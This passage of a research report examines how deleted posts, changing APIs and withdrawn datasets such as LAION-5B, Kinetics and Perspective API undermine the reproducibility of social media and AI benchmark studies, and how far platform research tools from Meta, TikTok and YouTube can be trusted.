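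Some Reddit posts seem to have disappeared only because the API doesn't return them. *PETLP* (2025) reports that few posts older than about six months could be found in 18 current affairs communities in June 2023, and concludes that Reddit limits how far back researchers can go. The API's cap of about 1,000 posts per list could produce the same pattern in busy communities, even if nobody had deleted anything.

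Professional videos on YouTube last much longer. *CineMME* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand video, uses 975 YouTube videos, 50 of which were unavailable in July 2026. *HAPACT* (2026) cites a channel of licensed film clips that lost only 0.3 percent of its videos over eight months of 2020. Neither figure is good evidence of how long political or amateur videos last.

Telegram rarely suspends accounts, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *How well can conspiracy theory content be measured on social media*, so most deletions there come from members and group administrators. *Message Deletion on Telegram* followed 25 groups and 25 channels of Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. During two periods in early 2022, a program downloaded recent messages about every 25 minutes. It checked them again seven months later. In the groups, text messages were especially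 likely to disappear. The loss changed the most common words, the topics that software identified and the ranking of linked websites. References between Telegram channels hardly changed, so a map of who forwards whom would be more reliable than an analysis of what people discussed.

Telegram makes missing data easy to spot because it numbers the messages in each channel consecutively. A jump from message 40 to message 43 means two are missing. Twitter datasets rarely have such a check. A researcher who searches for old tweets by keyword can't tell how many used to be there unless someone recorded them at the time.

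### How missing posts change a classifier's score

Losing posts from a dataset can change a classifier's test score even when the classifier stays the same. In an invented dataset of 10,000 posts, 2,000 are hateful. A classifier catches 80 percent of the hateful posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Some years later, 40 percent of the hateful posts and 75 percent of the others survive, and a second team tests the same classifier on the remaining posts.

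| | Original posts | Surviving posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,000 | 800 |
| Other posts | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Hateful posts caught | 1,600 | 640 |
| Hateful posts missed | 400 | 160 |
| Other posts wrongly flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. F1, which researchers often use to rank classifiers, combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). It falls here because hateful posts have shrunk from 20 to 12 percent of the dataset, so false alarms make up more of what the classifier flags. If hateful and non-hateful posts had survived at the same rate, F1 would have stayed at 0.80. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier gets right, rises from 92 to 93 percent, so the second team could report that the classifier had improved or worsened, depending on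 the measure.

This also makes comparisons between papers unfair. A newer classifier that scored 0.77 on the remaining posts would look worse than the old one, which has a published score of 0.80, even though the newer one outperforms it on the same posts.

The example assumes that the hateful posts the classifier catches are as likely to survive as the ones it misses. But a platform may first remove blatant hate, which is also the easiest to detect. If 35 percent of the caught posts and 60 percent of the missed ones survive, there are still 800 hateful posts, but recall falls to 0.70 and F1 to 0.67.

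The invented survival rates are realistic. In *The End of the Rehydration Era*, Assenmacher, Sen and colleagues rehydrated 12 datasets of abusive language and 19 of social bots. In the median abusive-language dataset, 69 percent of all tweets were still available, but only 54 percent of the harmful ones. For bot datasets, the medians were 75 percent of all accounts and 64 percent of the bots. The gap varied widely. TwiBot-20 still had 95 percent of its humans and 90 percent of its bots, while a dataset of bots from the US midterm elections had lost every bot.

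### Should researchers keep deleted posts?

People have good reasons to delete what they wrote. A teenager may regret a joke, and a protester may fear arrest. Keeping and sharing a full copy of the dataset would prevent the loss, but it would override their decision and could expose them to harassment or worse. EU data protection law includes a right to be forgotten, and other platforms besides X make researchers erase deleted posts. Meta sends them lists of content to erase, and TikTok makes them refresh their data at least every 30 days.

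The objection is strongest when private individuals delete their own posts, and weaker for politicians and for organized campaigns that delete the evidence. According to Zubiaga, Twitter had several public archives of deleted tweets shut down but let Politwoops keep those of politicians. Suspensions are different because the author didn't choose to remove the posts. But suspended users still have a right to privacy, and researchers often can't tell why a post is missing.

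The conflict is especially clear on Telegram, where a forwarded copy stays up after the sender deletes the original. *Methods and Ethics of Reconstructing Deleted Messages on Telegram* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Kilian Bühling, who used such copies to restore about 1 to 2 percent of messages to several datasets. Because other users thought these messages were worth forwarding, they may be worth more to a study than their number suggests. But someone also tried to withdraw them, so Bühling's method seems to conflict with the right to be forgotten, though Bruns notes that a project's purpose may sometimes outweigh that right.

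A controlled archive is one compromise. Ruiz and colleagues publish only post IDs but share the stored videos with academics whose requests they approve. The German National Library has collected German tweets and plans to let researchers use them on its own systems. Controlled access limits the harm from public copies, but it doesn't give people control over posts they have deleted. It also works only for material that someone saved in time, and only while the archive's keepers cooperate. Most dataset creators whom Assenmacher and colleagues contacted replied within days. But the creators of three abusive-language datasets that consisted only of IDs either didn't answer or couldn't supply the missing tweets. Küpfer asked Kim for the original data but didn't get it.

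Archives can also ask users for consent. *The Community Archive* (2026) holds over 5 million X posts volunteered by the owners of 244 accounts, who can withdraw their posts at any time. This respects users' choices to delete, but volunteers are unlikely to represent X's users as a whole, and people who post threats have little reason to take part.

Researchers can instead share features derived from the posts, such as word counts, labels or a classifier's scores. Küpfer could test whether the wording had changed only because Kim had published word counts from a sample of 5,000 violent tweets. Küpfer also suggests hashing, which replaces text with a code that is hard to reverse. Hashing single words gives weak protection, however, because anyone who knows the method can hash a dictionary and look for matches. With derived features or hashed text, a second team could rerun some analyses without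 reading the posts, but it couldn't check whether a human had labeled a post correctly or test a new language model that needs the actual words.

Sharing derived data doesn't fully resolve the conflict over deletion either. *SURGE* (2026), a dataset for studying how sentiment on social media changes over time, distributes data derived from posts but not their text. Its maintainers check which posts still exist before each new version and remove the rest. To reproduce an old result, a researcher needs the old version, which still contains data about posts that people have since deleted.

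Researchers can correct for missing posts statistically without having copies of the text. In the invented example, a researcher who knows the survival rates can count each surviving hateful post 2.5 times (1 divided by 0.40) and each other post 1.33 times (1 divided by 0.75). This restores the original numbers and the F1 of 0.80. But if blatant hate has disappeared faster than other hate, the same weights give an F1 of only 0.74, because they don't correct for differences within the hateful group. Weighting also can't restore a group that has vanished entirely, like the midterm bots.

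If a list of IDs is published with its labels, which take little effort to share, researchers can calculate the survival rate for each class. When a dataset has no labels, Elmas recommends comparing it with a sample recorded live, such as the archived 1 percent stream. The copy that Elmas used ends in 2021, and Twitter has since ended free API access, so newer datasets will be harder to correct this way.

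## Which AI benchmarks, corpora and tools stopped working?

AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with agreed answers. The comparison is fair only if everyone uses the same examples and scores them the same way. Many well-known benchmarks rely on tweets, videos, images or scoring services that belong to someone else, and several have shrunk, changed or shut down.

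### Twitter benchmarks and Botometer

Many benchmarks for detecting hate speech, rumors and bots are lists of tweet or account IDs with labels. Downloading 20,000 tweets costs at most $100 at X's 2026 prices, so for small benchmarks, missing tweets and accounts are a bigger problem than the price. Of the datasets that Assenmacher and colleagues downloaded again from their IDs, TwiBot-20 is still usable because most of its bots remain. The dataset of bots from the US midterm elections can no longer be used to test a detector because all of its bots are gone.

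Rumor benchmarks have an extra weakness because deleting a conversation's first tweet can ruin an entire example. They usually label whole conversations, since detectors learn from how people replied to a claim and passed it on, and retweets disappear with the original. Anyone who needs a complete benchmark has to ask its makers for a saved copy.

Botometer, a bot-scoring tool from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), used to fetch an account's data from Twitter and calculate a score on the spot. Botometer X, released in June 2024, only looks up scores based on data from before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. It has no scores for accounts opened since then, and it still gives the previous owner's score for an account that a spammer has since bought.

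Old and new Botometer scores aren't interchangeable either. Botometer X uses the BotometerLite model. Indiana University's *Botometer V4* warns that BotometerLite's scores correlate with the original Botometer's but differ because the two models use different features, algorithms and training data. Someone who repeats a 2020 study with Botometer X therefore changes the model as well as the date.

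Researchers who already hold an account's data may have another option, because Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* lists a way to calculate new scores from data that the user supplies. Katyal reported that no public version of Botometer ran on archived profiles, but if this method works as described, Katyal could have compared the two detectors.

### Videos that disappear from YouTube

Kinetics tests whether a program can recognize what people are doing in ten-second video clips, such as milking a goat or playing mahjong. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, released editions with 400, 600 and 700 types of action between 2017 and 2019, each as a list of YouTube links. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) reported that 89 percent of the training clips in the oldest edition were still available in October 2020. *MoViNets* (2021) put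 the loss at about 4 percent a year.

These two counts took place within a month of each other, and the later one found about 4,600 more clips from Kinetics-400, the oldest edition. Deleted videos rarely reappear in such numbers, so the difference probably arose during downloading, for example because YouTube blocks some videos in some countries. Two teams can therefore train on different sets of Kinetics-400 clips in the same month.

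Missing training clips also lower scores. When Smaira and colleagues trained the same model on 600 clips per action, it classified 58.1 percent of validation clips correctly, compared with 55.7 percent when they used 500 clips per action. A difference of 2.4 points could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

DeepMind responded with a new edition in 2020, adding clips for the 123 rarest actions so that every action had at least 700. Later researchers had a fuller benchmark, but their results still weren't comparable with old ones. DeepMind's own baseline model scored 59.3 percent with the new edition and 58.0 percent with its predecessor. Other researchers use saved copies. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) took its videos from the Common Visual Data Foundation, whose copy was much more complete than what remained on YouTube.

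AudioSet, which Google released in 2017, labels YouTube clips by sound, as Kinetics labels them by action. It has about 2.1 million ten-second clips and 527 kinds of sound. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024) explains that researchers share links instead of recordings because YouTube's terms restrict downloading. *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022) used 1,772,023 training clips, while *MAViL* (2022), published two months later, used about 1.97 million. The test sets also differed, with 17,249 clips in the first study and about 19,000 in the second.

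The team with the smaller collection published the IDs of its clips, so other teams can at least compare results on the clips they have in common. *FSD50K* (2020) is a more stable alternative. Its 51,197 recordings come from the sound library Freesound, and anyone can download them as files. But AudioSet is about 40 times larger, so FSD50K can't replace it for training large models.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

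The nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on images from the list. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10 percent of the links were dead.

LAION withdrew the whole dataset on December 19, 2023, because David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 1,008 working links in it to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel described the search in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

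The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on August 30, 2024. LAION (2024) had already calculated a hash of each image in early 2023, a short code that changes if the file does, so that users could detect whether an image had been replaced. Child-protection organizations in Britain and Canada keep hashes of known abuse images. By comparing its hashes with theirs and with others from Thiel, LAION removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open an image. Teams that still hold the old dataset can clean their copies by deleting every entry that is missing from the new one.

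LAION also filtered out other explicit or suspicious material. The new list has 5.53 billion entries, about 320 million fewer than the original, and the filters LAION describes account for at most 176 million of the missing entries. A study that switches to Re-LAION-5B is therefore not an exact reproduction. But restoring the original would be wrong because it would mean distributing links to abuse images.

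LAION says Re-LAION-5B makes research fully reproducible. Researchers can all use the same list of image links, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that nobody can guarantee the links still lead to the images. Models trained on the old images have also remained available after the original dataset was withdrawn. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but called for developers to withdraw these "tainted models". Runway ML took down one older version of Stable Diffusion that same week.

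### Websites that refuse crawlers

Website owners can also keep a page online but restrict crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They do this in their terms of service or in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers should leave alone. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers, audited 14,000 web domains whose text had gone into AI training corpora. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) reported in *Consent in Crisis* that in a single year, new robots.txt restrictions had fully closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used corpus. Among C4's most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the corpus.

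Saved copies of C4 still exist, so researchers can rerun old experiments on it. But they can't collect a new version from the same sites without ignoring many owners' wishes. Because a crawler can ignore robots.txt, its restrictions most affect the people who follow it, including academics whom the owners may not have meant to block.

Figures from 2026 suggest that refused downloads are now about as big a problem as dead links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) tried 372 million image links from DataComp, another large collection of web images, and could download 76 percent. Servers refused access to 6.5 percent and reported 6.4 percent as not found. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) checked web sources that AI systems had cited in answers to expert questions. The source was dead for 11 percent of the claims, and the download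 failed for another 36 percent for other reasons, including blocks, robots.txt rules and ordinary connection errors. Neither study repeated the 2024 audit, so they don't show how fast restrictions have spread since.

The losses can be large even for scholarly material. *RefinedGAW* (2026) shares a corpus of German academic websites as links. In August 2026, only 36 percent of a sample of web pages and 40 percent of PDFs could be downloaded, and 23 percent of the PDFs were identical to the archived files.

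### A toxicity meter that kept changing

The Google subsidiary Jigsaw changed its Perspective API while researchers were using it as a measuring instrument. The free tool has scored the toxicity of text since 2017. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of those papers and to filter the models' training data in 29.

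Perspective gives a comment a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the people who labeled the training examples could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of that definition. The score is based only on the first 501 characters of the text, not on who wrote it or to whom.

The score is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, on a scale that Jigsaw set using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80 percent of readers would object, or that the comment is twice as bad as one with 0.4. Researchers choose a cutoff, such as 0.5 or 0.7, and count any text that scores above it as toxic.

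RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests how readily a language model produces abusive text, relies on Perspective's scores. It uses about 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cuts each sentence in two. The model under test continues the first part, called the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation.

In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the original material with Perspective (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (the paper's text gives 49 percent). Only about 5,000 of the 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the scale remained there.

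HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that uses RealToxicityPrompts, adds models over time and had kept the scores of earlier ones, so it was comparing models scored by different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, HELM's team rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which was enough to change the rank of 24 of the 37. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic. The ranks of the least toxic models hardly changed.

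Pozzobon and colleagues found the same problem in research on making models less toxic. UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2 percent in its paper and 23.6 percent when they rescored it with Perspective. The UDDIA paper had copied the scores for competing methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked worse against these competitors than its paper had reported.

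The experiment doesn't show which version of Perspective was better. Insults and slang change, so a toxicity detector that never changes would become less accurate. But Jigsaw didn't let researchers choose a fixed version, and it said it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' outputs with the date they were scored, and to rescore all outputs before comparing them. They also suggested that leaderboard maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model.

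Researchers won't be able to rescore text with Perspective after December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February. It offers no help with switching and names no replacement, saying only that various tools have taken inspiration from Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues find drawbacks in all the main alternatives. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's own competition data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service could repeat the original problem, since OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that follow a written policy, so results depend on who writes it. In *Google Perspective API*, staff at the forum software company Discourse recommend general language models.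 These may suit moderators, but researchers would still need to record the exact model and prompt.

A downloaded open model with a published prompt is the safest of these for reproducible research, because no company can retrain it remotely. Its scores won't match Perspective's, but matching them has limited value where Perspective performed poorly. On tweets by members of the US Congress, for example, Perspective's best F1 for detecting incivility was only 0.33.

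### What remains of Moltbook's early days

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf), opened in late January 2026. Its API limits how fast outsiders can collect posts, so research teams captured different parts of its post history. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) covers 51.7 percent of the posts from the first 12 days. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting et al., 2026) covers only 3,050 posts because of the limits.

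Larger public copies include *The Moltbook Files* (2026) and the collection used in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Gautam, Olstad and colleagues built a third, described in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), by checking for new posts every two minutes. *Autoreflection* (2026) uses a fourth, compiled by Xirui Li.

| Copy | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
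| Li's dataset, used in *Autoreflection* | January 27 to February 8 | 290,251 | 1.8 million |
| *The Moltbook Files* | First 12 days | 232,000 | 2.2 million |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | January 27 to March 29 | About 2.2 million | About 11.3 million |
| Gautam and colleagues | January 27 to April 14 | 2.6 million | 1.2 million |

A study's result could depend on which copy it uses. Gautam and colleagues' archive covers the longest period but has about a ninth as many comments as the copy that ends in March, so it is much weaker for studying conversations. Their program captured fewer than 10 percent of the 371,085 posts that agents published on February 9.

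It is unclear whether anyone could still collect these posts. Meta bought Moltbook in March (Fortune, 2026), and Moltbook revised its terms of service within days (Digital Today). Gautam and colleagues were still collecting posts in mid-April, so the sale didn't immediately end access. But a new download would miss any posts deleted since then and show current vote counts instead of the early ones.

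Anyone can repeat the calculations in *Autoreflection*, published in August, because it used only Li's saved copy. But none of the copies can prove that agents wrote the posts. An alarming post about agents developing a secret language came from a person who had exploited a security flaw, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*.

### What makes a benchmark repairable

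Repairing a benchmark depends mostly on what someone saved before it broke and whether they are allowed to share it. General web archives are a poor substitute for a copy saved on purpose. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) looked up 1,000 dead image links in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and found records for only 21.3 percent.

*Public Domain 12M* (2024) uses public-domain images, so the project can legally host the files itself. It was designed from the start so that any image that has to be removed can be replaced with a similar one from about 25 million spares, matched on content, size and visual quality. Google couldn't do the same with AudioSet's recordings because it doesn't own the copyright in users' videos.

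A saved list of hashes lets users check whether files downloaded from elsewhere are the originals. Without one, they may not notice a substitution. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* found that 11.8 percent of cited links were dead according to server status codes. The share that no longer led to the cited content was 16.0 percent when the study also counted error pages and replacements that servers had reported as successful.

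Researchers can test new systems on replacement examples, but old scores become comparable only if someone can rerun the old systems or has kept their outputs. Pozzobon and colleagues could correct HELM's ranking because HELM had kept its outputs. Researchers could also run those outputs through a new toxicity classifier after Perspective closes.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare future classifiers with Perspective on those texts. But the archive can't be used to rebuild Perspective or score new texts. It contains only IDs and scores, and some of the underlying datasets are also just lists of IDs, so some scores may belong to posts that nobody can retrieve.

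Meta avoided this outcome with Dynabench, a benchmarking platform it started, by transferring it to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and annotation guidelines, which would let researchers keep running the models after the service ends.

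## Can the official research tools be trusted?

Several large platforms now run tools or programs for researchers. Researchers who rely on them depend on the company both for access and for what each search returns.

### What Meta offers

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with two tools. The Meta Content Library is a website for searching public posts on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels. The Content Library API lets researchers query most of the same collection with programs, but only inside a clean room, a closed computing environment that they log in to remotely.

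According to Meta's *Get access*, applicants must belong to a university or a not-for-profit research organization, so freelance researchers and commercial newsrooms don't qualify. CASD, a French secure data center, reviews applications in two to three weeks, and Meta then takes about another two to three weeks to process them.

The collection includes posts from Facebook Pages, groups and events, and from Facebook profiles and personal Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 100 followers. Meta excludes China, North Korea, South Korea and Togo, and may leave out age-restricted posts. A researcher can retrieve up to 500,000 records a week.

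Approved researchers can download posts from the website if the account that posted them is verified or has at least 25,000 followers (15,000 for Facebook Pages). They can't take posts out of the clean room, only results such as tables, charts and code. Meta doesn't ask to review manuscripts, but it asks researchers to tell it when they publish a study.

Meta can end the Content Library contract at any time for any reason, can demand that researchers delete the data, and doesn't guarantee that the data are accurate or complete. The contract also bans using the data "for benchmarking purposes", which, read broadly, could cover a study that tests the Content Library against another source.

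### What TikTok and YouTube offer

TikTok launched its Research API in 2023. It is open to universities in the US, the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and to not-for-profit research organizations in the EU, according to the criteria quoted in *When Research APIs Close the Door* by KInIT, a Slovak research institute. TikTok also requires applicants to have relevant expertise, an ethics review and independence from commercial interests, as listed in its *Research Tools*. KInIT waited 21 months for working access.

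TikTok's research API returns public videos, comments and account details of users aged 18 and over. Researchers can make 1,000 requests a day, each for up to 100 videos or comments. University researchers can save the results on their own computers, but they must refresh the data every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns. Other researchers work in an environment that TikTok runs, where its staff check larger queries before releasing the results.

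TikTok's terms have also required researchers to send the company a copy of their work at least 30 days before publication, according to UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API*. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* objects that TikTok could use that time to prepare a rebuttal. Hypothetically, TikTok could also delete the underlying posts, and the refresh rule would then require the researchers to delete their copies.

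YouTube's researcher program gives approved academics a higher quota on its ordinary API, which returns information about videos, channels and comments. *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that YouTube, like TikTok, required researchers to refresh their data regularly and submit an advance copy of their research, and banned them from sharing data. But YouTube let researchers stop refreshing when an analysis needed fixed data, which makes it easier for the original team to rerun its analysis.

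### What TikTok's API leaves out

To find out what an API omits, researchers need an independent list of what it should return. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling et al., 2025) used about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated. The API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team then scraped TikTok's website to see which of those were still public.

About 36 percent of the missing videos had been deleted or made private. Repeated requests recovered another 18 percent. The remaining 46 percent, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but unavailable through the API. Some came from Canadian creators, who are excluded according to TikTok's documentation, and others were ads. The team found no clear explanation for about 6 percent of the full collection.

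Part of the problem was that when a request for a batch of 100 videos included some that were no longer public, the API sometimes left out public ones as well. Requesting videos one at a time avoids this, but the team calculated that checking its roughly 32,000 remaining videos twice this way would take about 64 days.

The team ran a second test in May 2025 to see how widespread the problem was. The researchers used the API to request ten videos, all at least three days old, from each of 339 creators in TikTok's German feed. The API returned all ten videos for 69 percent of the creators and none for five of them, including the British newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers.

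TikTok can take 48 hours to add a new video to the API. TikTok says it makes nearly all its removals within a day, so most of the videos that moderators take down probably never appear in the API, which makes it a poor tool for studying moderation.

TikTok's API has also returned wrong numbers. *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson et al., 2025) found that the API's engagement counts were often well below those on TikTok. TikTok appeared to fix the problem in September 2024, according to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, but by then it had affected research on that year's European elections. TikTok still warns that view counts may be up to ten days old.

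These gaps make it risky to draw conclusions from videos missing from the API's results. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) requested more than a million videos and received 577,517. TikTok's documentation attributes such shortfalls to deleted and private videos, and the study treated its own shortfall as a sign of how much content had disappeared. Since the API also omits public videos, that method could overestimate deletion.

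In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) ran the same queries through the API and two scraping tools in August 2025. The tools gave consistent results only when asked for a particular user's videos. For hashtags and keywords, the videos they returned differed in date and popularity. The scrapers aren't a perfect standard for comparison, because they collect only what TikTok's website shows, and nobody outside TikTok has the full list of videos. Even so, two teams that study the same hashtag with different tools may get different results just because of the tools.

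### Why assessments of Meta's library disagree

Meta's own tests of the Content Library look excellent. For its *Search quality approach*, Meta ran about 50 one-word searches in December 2024 and compared the results with an internal database. The median search for Facebook or Instagram posts returned 99 percent of the posts it should have.

An independent audit, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, got a much worse result. It recorded the posts that Instagram recommended to one test account before the 2024 US election and the posts that TikTok recommended to another before the 2025 German election. Researchers could retrieve about half of the Instagram posts and three quarters of the TikTok posts.

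Meta's assessment counted only posts that its rules make available to researchers, whereas the audit started with what a user saw. A tool can therefore return nearly everything it is supposed to and still omit much of what people see.

The Instagram figure is also out of date. It matches the share of posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, a threshold that Meta now applies only to downloads. Meta lowered the threshold for viewing posts to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Only 2.5 percent of the recorded posts came from accounts with fewer than 100 followers, and the share that researchers can't view may be even smaller because Meta includes business and creator accounts of any size.

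For TikTok, deletion could explain almost the whole gap, since 23 percent of the recorded posts had disappeared by early March 2025 and the API couldn't return a quarter of them. The audit's 75 percent return rate is therefore weak evidence that the API itself was at fault. This doesn't contradict the finding of Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, because they checked separately whether each missing video was still public.

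The audit has stronger evidence that the tools leave out details about posts. For one Instagram post, Instagram sent the user's browser 236 fields of data. The Content Library API provided 100 of them and the Library's website 14. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks, reduced distribution and signs of AI-generated content. Many of the others may be useless to researchers, so which fields are missing matters more than how many. Without a label for reduced distribution, a researcher can't tell whether a post reached few people because users ignored it or because Meta limited its reach.

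Meta's own tests also found that averages such as engagement differed between the search results for Facebook posts and its internal database. About 40 percent of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Some of the differences may come from errors in the database, which includes posts that researchers aren't supposed to see. The test covered only posts from the previous two days, so it didn't measure how well the tool finds older ones.

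### YouTube searches that drift

YouTube's search API can return different videos for the same search. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) repeated identical searches for about three months and compared the results using Jaccard similarity, the number of videos two lists share divided by the number of distinct videos across both. For some topics, the similarity fell to about 0.3. Two lists of 100 videos with that similarity share about 46, since 46 / (100 + 100 − 46) is about 0.30.

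The results can change much faster. *Watching Popular Musicians Learn by Ear* (2024) searched for videos about learning songs by ear, and dozens disappeared from the results between searches only minutes apart. The study therefore merged the results of five searches into a list of 255 videos.

Deleted videos can't be the main cause of the instability, because requests for specific video IDs didn't show the same problem. A second team should therefore start from the original list of IDs, since repeating the search may leave it studying mostly different videos. Merging several searches, as the music researchers did, gives a fuller list but not a random sample.

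### The half of US users missing from Social Science One

Researchers can also receive seriously incomplete data without noticing. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data without letting the company approve their findings. Its main dataset, released in 2020, contained estimates of how many people had viewed, clicked and shared each of about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, broken down by age, gender and country. Facebook added random noise to the numbers to protect privacy, so researchers expected small errors.

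In August 2021, Facebook published a separate report on its most widely viewed content. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared it with the dataset and found that the numbers didn't match. The New York Times reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) that Facebook then admitted the dataset left out about half of its US users, those who hadn't interacted with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Facebook apologized and blamed a technical error.

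A study of how much misinformation Americans saw on Facebook would therefore have described only the more politically engaged half of them. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second set of numbers.

### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

Data can also be accurate but come from an unusual period. In Meta's joint project with academics on the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of the feed algorithm on about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). For three months from late September 2020, some saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm.

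People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm wasn't in its normal state, because Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that these measures, which Meta later reversed, cut views of misinformation by about a quarter. The people who kept the algorithm had therefore seen less misinformation than they normally would.

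Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They replied that their experiment compared the two feeds as they operated at the time, and that they had already cautioned in the paper that results might differ under other conditions.

That reply answers only part of the criticism. The comparison is fair for those three months because the team assigned people to the feeds at random. But readers can't learn from a general warning about other conditions that Meta changed the algorithm during the study, or in which direction that might push the results. The critique casts less doubt on the finding about attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not what they believed. The usual algorithm might still have affected attitudes differently.

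### Why a clean room can prevent reproduction

In principle, a clean room is a good place to reproduce a study. A second team could log in and run the original code on the same stored posts, without anyone sending personal data to another university. Meta already lets researchers save a search with all its settings and share it with others who use the same environment.

On the first of every month, Meta deletes all query results from its clean room and keeps only the code, notes and charts, according to Meta's *Data deletion*. A team that finishes an analysis on June 20 will still have its charts on July 1, but not the posts behind them. Meta suggests running the searches again, but warns that the new results "will not match exactly" because some posts will no longer be visible.

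Changes to the tool can alter the results further. Meta has lowered its follower thresholds, so a repeated search includes posts that the original couldn't find. In November 2024, Meta changed the default order of post searches from newest first to most viewed first. Code that takes the first 1,000 results without specifying an order will now collect popular posts instead of recent ones. Since November 2025, the filter for "verified" accounts has included people who pay for a badge. Meta also retires old versions of the API, so a team repeating a study may have to rewrite the original code before it will run.

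Meta exempts approved research on systemic risks (broadly, society-wide harms) in the EU from the monthly deletion. This helps the original team keep its data, but a second team still needs its own approval because Meta's terms forbid researchers from sharing their access, even with collaborators.

The clean room also makes it hard to check the data against an independent source, which is how researchers found the errors in TikTok's API and Social Science One. Users of Meta's own environment can't upload other datasets, according to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, and they can't export the API's posts to compare them elsewhere. Researchers can still compare published totals or posts they are allowed to download, but these cover only part of the collection.

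The alternative is a clean room run by SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive. It offers more software and reviews results before export, but researchers still can't export posts. Meta's own environment is free, but SOMAR (2026) introduced a fee of $371 a month, plus $1,000 for new users. A new team would pay $5,452 for a year, which is a lot for someone who only wants to check a published paper.

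Closed environments can also disrupt long-running projects. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) describes a Canadian project that automatically collected political posts from several platforms. The project lost its Facebook coverage when CrowdTangle closed, because its software couldn't pull data out of Meta's clean room.

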